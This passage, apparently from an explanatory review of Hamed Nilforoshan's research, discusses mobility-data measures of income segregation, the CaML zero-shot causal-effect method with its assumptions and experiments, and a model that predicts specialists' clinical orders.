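| Within 10 m and 1 minute, three times in a row | 1% | 0.39 | 0.78 |
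| On at least three different days | 2% | 0.56 | 0.77 |

Most recorded pairs met only on roads, but removing them barely changed the ranking of cities. The links between segregation, city size and hub location held under every definition. People who met repeatedly were more alike, so the main measure probably understates segregation among acquaintances. Encounters also correlated with Facebook friendships across pairs of counties, with a rank correlation of 0.85. These checks make it unlikely that passing traffic produced the result, although they don't show whether a given pair spoke.

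The link between segregation and population does depend, at least for race, on measuring when people visit a place as well as where they go. In an earlier study of racial segregation, Athey and colleagues treated two people as exposed to each other if they had visited the same 153-metre square at any time within four months. Using that measure, Nilforoshan and colleagues found no significant link between racial segregation and population. Using their own time-sensitive measure, they found a rank correlation of 0.31. They attribute the difference to their measure's greater precision, since rich and poor people may use the same park at different hours.

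Privacy concerns are harder to address with a robustness check. SafeGraph said that its partner apps obtained opt-in consent, including for research, and it removed names and email addresses. But the method traces each phone to a particular property, and an address can often identify a person. The team kept the data on a secure server under Stanford's ethics rules, published only area-level scores, and shifted the homes on its maps by up to 100 metres. These steps help prevent readers of the paper from identifying people, but they do not limit what SafeGraph, or another buyer of similar data, could work out.

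### Later mobility studies

Researchers have since varied the data and the definition of contact. *Time-space dynamics of income segregation in the city of Milan*, published in September 2025, uses stays of 20 minutes within a 200-metre radius, which excludes passing traffic but allows greater distances. *Latent patterns of urban mixing in mobility analysis across five global cities* (2026) draws on more than 200,000 travel-diary entries from Boston, Chicago, Hong Kong, London and São Paulo. Diaries track movement less finely than phones, but they include detailed socioeconomic information about each traveller, so researchers don't have to infer it from estimated rent. *Varying relationships between experienced income segregation and travel behaviour*, from December 2025, examines how the link between segregation and travel differs across neighbourhoods and urban settings, which a single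 score per city doesn't show.

In the most direct refinement, *The scales of urban mobility shape socioeconomic mixing*, Renninger, Kotov and Cabrera (2026) analysed data from about 20 million devices in 226 urban areas of France, Germany and the United Kingdom. They divided trips into short, medium and long by fitting three overlapping distributions to the trip lengths in each neighbourhood. For nine cities, they compared the economic standing of the areas where trips began and ended. Long trips accounted for 33% of travel but 42% of encounters between groups. Mixing fell by up to a third in simulations that replaced long trips with shorter ones.

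This agrees with the American finding that people meet a wider range of others away from home. However, nine cities are too few to test the gap between large and small ones, and a visit to a richer district is weaker evidence of an encounter than two phones in the same place. The result also complicates the advice on hubs, because many planners now favour the "15-minute city", where residents can meet most daily needs close to home, and Renninger and colleagues warn that shorter travel may reduce mixing. Local centres on the boundaries between rich and poor districts might limit that loss, but the simulations didn't test this, since they changed only where people went and not where shops and workplaces were.

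## Machine learning for treatment effects and clinical orders

The usual methods estimate a drug's effect by comparing people who took it with people who did not, so they cannot be used for a new drug until some patients have taken it. In *Zero-shot causal learning*, Nilforoshan, Moor and colleagues (2023) tried to predict a new drug's effect from data on older drugs. Nilforoshan was also a middle author on another medical paper that year, on predicting which tests and procedures specialists will order.

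### Effects that differ from person to person

The 2023 method predicts the *conditional average treatment effect*, or CATE:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

This is the average effect among people with the recorded features x. In the tutoring example, a tutor raised marks by 7.5 on average, but by 10 for the two weaker pupils and by 5 for the two stronger ones. A school short of tutors would need the separate figures to decide which pupils should get one.

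Each drug has its own CATE, τ(w, x) = E[Y(w) − Y(0) | X = x], where w is a list of numbers describing the drug. *Zero-shot prediction* means estimating this effect for a drug that is not in the training data.

### One patient and one new drug

The method, CaML (causal meta-learning), treats each past drug as a separate learning task. For each drug, it estimates the effect from a group of recipients and a group of non-recipients. It then trains a single model on all the tasks, using descriptions of both the person and the drug.

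Suppose a doctor is considering a new arthritis drug for Ines, who has weak kidneys. The doctor is worried about pancytopenia, a dangerous shortage of all three types of blood cell. Nobody has taken the new drug, but 1,000 patients like Ines took an older one, drug A, and 12 of them developed pancytopenia. (These numbers are invented.) CaML uses the non-recipients to predict what each patient's risk would have been without drug A, which here is 0.2%. It then gives each recipient a label:

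label = Y − predicted risk without the drug.

Y is 1 for the 12 patients who fell ill, so their label is 0.998. The other 988 patients have a label of −0.002. No single label is a plausible effect, but their average is 0.010, which means drug A raised the risk by one percentage point in patients like Ines. Statisticians call these labels *pseudo-outcomes*. This formula comes from an existing method, the RA-learner, and CaML can use other formulas instead.

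The single model, Ψ(w, x), then learns to predict the labels. Training minimises

the average over drugs of the average over patients of (label − Ψ(w, x))²,

so each drug counts equally, however many people took it. In practice, the team used an algorithm called Reptile. It copies the model, trains the copy briefly on one drug, moves the original part of the way towards the copy, and repeats this with another drug. This changes the objective slightly, to the error that remains after the brief training.

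The doctor can now enter Ines's records and the new drug's description. Suppose another old drug, B, raised the risk by 0.2 points in similar patients, and the new drug's description lies three quarters of the way from B to A. A model that drew a straight line between the two old drugs would predict a rise of 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.8 points. CaML's neural network can learn more complicated patterns from hundreds of drugs.

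### What the method assumes

The most important assumption, which the tutoring example also needed without random assignment, is that no unmeasured factor influences both who gets a drug and who falls ill. Suppose doctors gave drug A to the patients with the most severe arthritis, the records did not show severity, and severity alone caused 12 cases per 1,000. The labels would still average 0.010 even though the drug did nothing, and CaML would carry that error into its prediction for Ines's new drug.

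Two further conditions apply to each past drug. Patients of every kind must have had some chance of both taking and not taking it, because otherwise there is nobody suitable to compare them with. The recorded outcome must also be the potential outcome for the treatment as described, a condition that could fail if the records listed very different doses under one name.

For a new drug, CaML also has to assume that drugs with similar descriptions have similar effects. If the new drug damages blood cells in a way that its description leaves out, the prediction for Ines could be badly wrong. *Intervention Generalization* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues, 2023), from the same NeurIPS conference, makes the general point that when experiments cover few of the possible interventions, the data do not determine the effects of new ones without strong assumptions.

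Nilforoshan and colleagues proved an error bound for a simplified setting with n drugs, m patients per drug, effects between 0 and 1, and label noise of at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's mean squared error on new drugs exceeds that of the best available model by no more than

8(1 + ε)R + 8√[(1 + ε)R ln(1/δ) / n] + (1 + ε)√[(32Cβ² + 2(1 + ε)²/m) ln(1/δ) / n] + 2 ln(1/δ) / (3n).

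R measures how easily the models under consideration can fit random labels. β limits how sharply predicted effects change with the drug's description, and C depends on how the descriptions are distributed. More patients per drug shrink the term containing m but do not change Cβ², so adding patients on the same drugs cannot make up for a lack of different drugs.

The bound is too loose to serve as a guarantee. With 745 drugs and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 0.003, equivalent to a typical error of five percentage points, while fewer than 0.3% of patients in the paper's main experiment had the side effect. The proof also covers ordinary training, not Reptile, and assumes that the same mix of patients takes every drug.

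### Insurance claims

That experiment used over 3.5 billion insurance claims from 30.6 million US patients. The team predicted whether a patient would develop pancytopenia within 90 days of first taking a drug. They described each patient with 443,940 counts of past diagnoses, procedures, test results and prescriptions. They described each drug using a knowledge graph, a network that links drugs to related facts such as the proteins they act on.

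The data covered 745 drugs. The team held out ten known to cause pancytopenia and excluded from training anyone who had ever taken one. Some competing methods trained on half of the data for each test drug, while CaML and the other competing methods trained on none of it. The main score, RATE, is the average estimated effect among the patients a method ranks as most at risk, minus the average among all recipients of the drug.

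| Method | Trained on the test drug? | RATE, top 0.1% of patients | RATE, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-learner | yes | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| T-learner | yes | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| CaML | no | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| T-learner with meta-learning | no | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| CaML without meta-learning | no | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| GraphITE | no | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| SIN | no | 0.00 | 0.00 |

CaML beat six of the seven baselines trained directly on data from the test interventions and tied with the seventh, the RA-learner, though the abstract says it outperformed "even strong baselines" of this kind. The result is still impressive because CaML's training data included nobody who had taken the drug being tested. CaML also beat every competitor on pairs of unseen drugs after training only on single drugs, though this test covered just five pairs.

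It is less clear that the scores measure causal effects. The team had to estimate each patient's effect for scoring and used the same subtraction that produced the training labels. An unmeasured factor that biased the labels would bias the scores too, and CaML could score well by reproducing the bias. A RATE of 0.48 means the drugs appeared to raise the risk by 48 percentage points more in the top group than on average. Some of that difference could come from illness that had already begun and that the records captured only in part. The comparison is also with other drugs rather than with no treatment, because the team started the 90-day count for non-recipients on a day when they received a randomly chosen drug.

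It is also unclear how much the drug descriptions contributed. The team found that removing meta-learning from CaML lowered RATE by 15–22%, and they also tested a different formula for the labels, but both tests kept the descriptions. A model could score well by identifying patients who are vulnerable to many drugs, while making little use of information about the specific drug.

### Cell lines and simple averages

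The second experiment largely avoids hidden confounding, because a laboratory can treat one batch of cells and leave a clone of it untreated. Nilforoshan and colleagues used measurements of how 10,325 small molecules changed gene activity in 99 cell lines. They tested CaML on about 300 molecules and 11 cell lines, none of which appeared in training. On the 50 genes that responded most, its mean squared error was 3.56, compared with 3.58 for GraphITE and 3.78 for a simple mean. On the top 20 genes, the figures were 3.78, 3.82 and 4.11. CaML had the lowest error in both cases, but it improved on the mean by only 6–8%.

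Failure to outperform simple averages has since become a serious problem for this kind of research. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models on predicting how cells respond when researchers alter one or two genes, and none beat the simple baselines. *Systema*, published the same month, reports similar results on ten datasets for three established methods, including GEARS, which CaML co-authors Yusuf Roohani and Leskovec had developed with Kexin Huang.

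These studies alter genes, so their scores are not directly comparable with CaML's. *LLM-Guided Retrieval for Prediction of Molecular Perturbation Responses* (2026) is closer, since it predicts responses to molecules. It uses several simple baselines, including a cell line's average response to all the training drugs and the average effect of the known drugs most similar to the new one. The insurance experiment had no equivalent of the first baseline, which would have predicted for each patient the average effect of past drugs on similar people. Such a baseline would show how much CaML gained from knowing which drug the patient was taking.

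Other recent work instead predicts a known intervention's effect in a new cell line. In one test in *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), the average effect of the same intervention in other cell lines had the highest correlation with the measured changes, ahead of ten trained models. Newer methods sometimes do better. For the liver-cancer line HepG2, *OCCAM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.23 for effects copied from other cell lines. But across all its tests, the model led in only 5 of 12 comparisons once simple baselines were included. On the stem-cell line H1, all five deep-learning models had at least ten times the absolute error of a baseline that used the average of untreated cells. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (November 2026) describes a linear model that trains in minutes on an ordinary processor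 and beats a competing method, COMPASS-X, across four held-out cell lines.

*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, concludes that "the jury is still out", partly because the ranking of methods depends on the measure of success.

Zero-shot predictions can also supplement an experiment. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) uses language models to predict each trial participant's outcome under each treatment, then combines those predictions with the trial's own data. According to the paper, a zero-shot prediction cannot adapt to local practices or to how the trial delivers the treatment. Ines's doctor would face the same limitation and would have no trial data to correct for it.

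### Predicting what specialists order

Patients can wait months to see a specialist, who may then order tests that the family doctor could have arranged at the start. *Graph-based clinical recommender* (Fouladvand, Reyes Gomez and colleagues, 2023), published in the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics*, presents a model that predicts those orders at the time of referral. Nilforoshan was third of ten authors. He worked on the methods and the model and helped edit the manuscript.

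The data came from about 6,800 referrals to Stanford's endocrinology clinic, which treats hormone disorders, and 2,007 to its haematology clinic, which treats blood disorders. The team built a network with one node for each patient and one for each type of order, and linked patients to the procedures they had already had. The model used these links and the patient's diagnoses and laboratory results to predict which new orders the specialist would place.

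The model ranked a procedure that the specialist had ordered above one that the specialist had not ordered 88% of the time in endocrinology and 84% of the time in haematology. The best earlier systems did so 80% and 79% of the time. The team also compared the model with the checklists that doctors use.

| Clinic | Source of suggestions | Suggestions that specialists ordered | Specialists' orders that it suggested |
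|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrinology | Model | 60% | 27% |
| Endocrinology | Checklist | 16% | 28% |
| Haematology | Model | 44% | 38% |
| Haematology | Checklist | 27% | 71% |

In endocrinology, the model found about as many of the orders as the checklist did, with far fewer unnecessary suggestions. In haematology, the checklist suggested more procedures that nobody ordered but missed far fewer that specialists wanted. The checklist figures cover only the 315 test patients, out of 603, whose reason for referral the checklist addressed, so they overstate its usefulness for the clinic as a whole.

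None of these figures measures whether a procedure helped patients. The model learns to predict what doctors order, not how a procedure affects the patient. It would be scored as correct for recommending a blood test that specialists order for everyone out of habit, even if the result never changed anyone's care, and as wrong for recommending a valuable test that they overlook. Fouladvand and colleagues acknowledged that the recorded orders may be wrong and called for follow-up studies of patients' outcomes.

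The predictions could still save time, because a test that the specialist would order anyway could be done before the appointment. Finding out whether patients benefit would take an experiment, such as giving the recommendations to a random half of family doctors and comparing how quickly the two groups' patients were diagnosed and how they fared afterwards.

### Publications after 2023

Like the dblp list, ML Anthology's *Nilforoshan, Hamed* contained nothing later than 2023 as of July 2026. Both lists omit a 2022 *Nature Communications* paper on diet and local food environments, which Nilforoshan wrote with Tim Althoff, Jenna Hua and Leskovec, so they could also be missing later work outside computer science.
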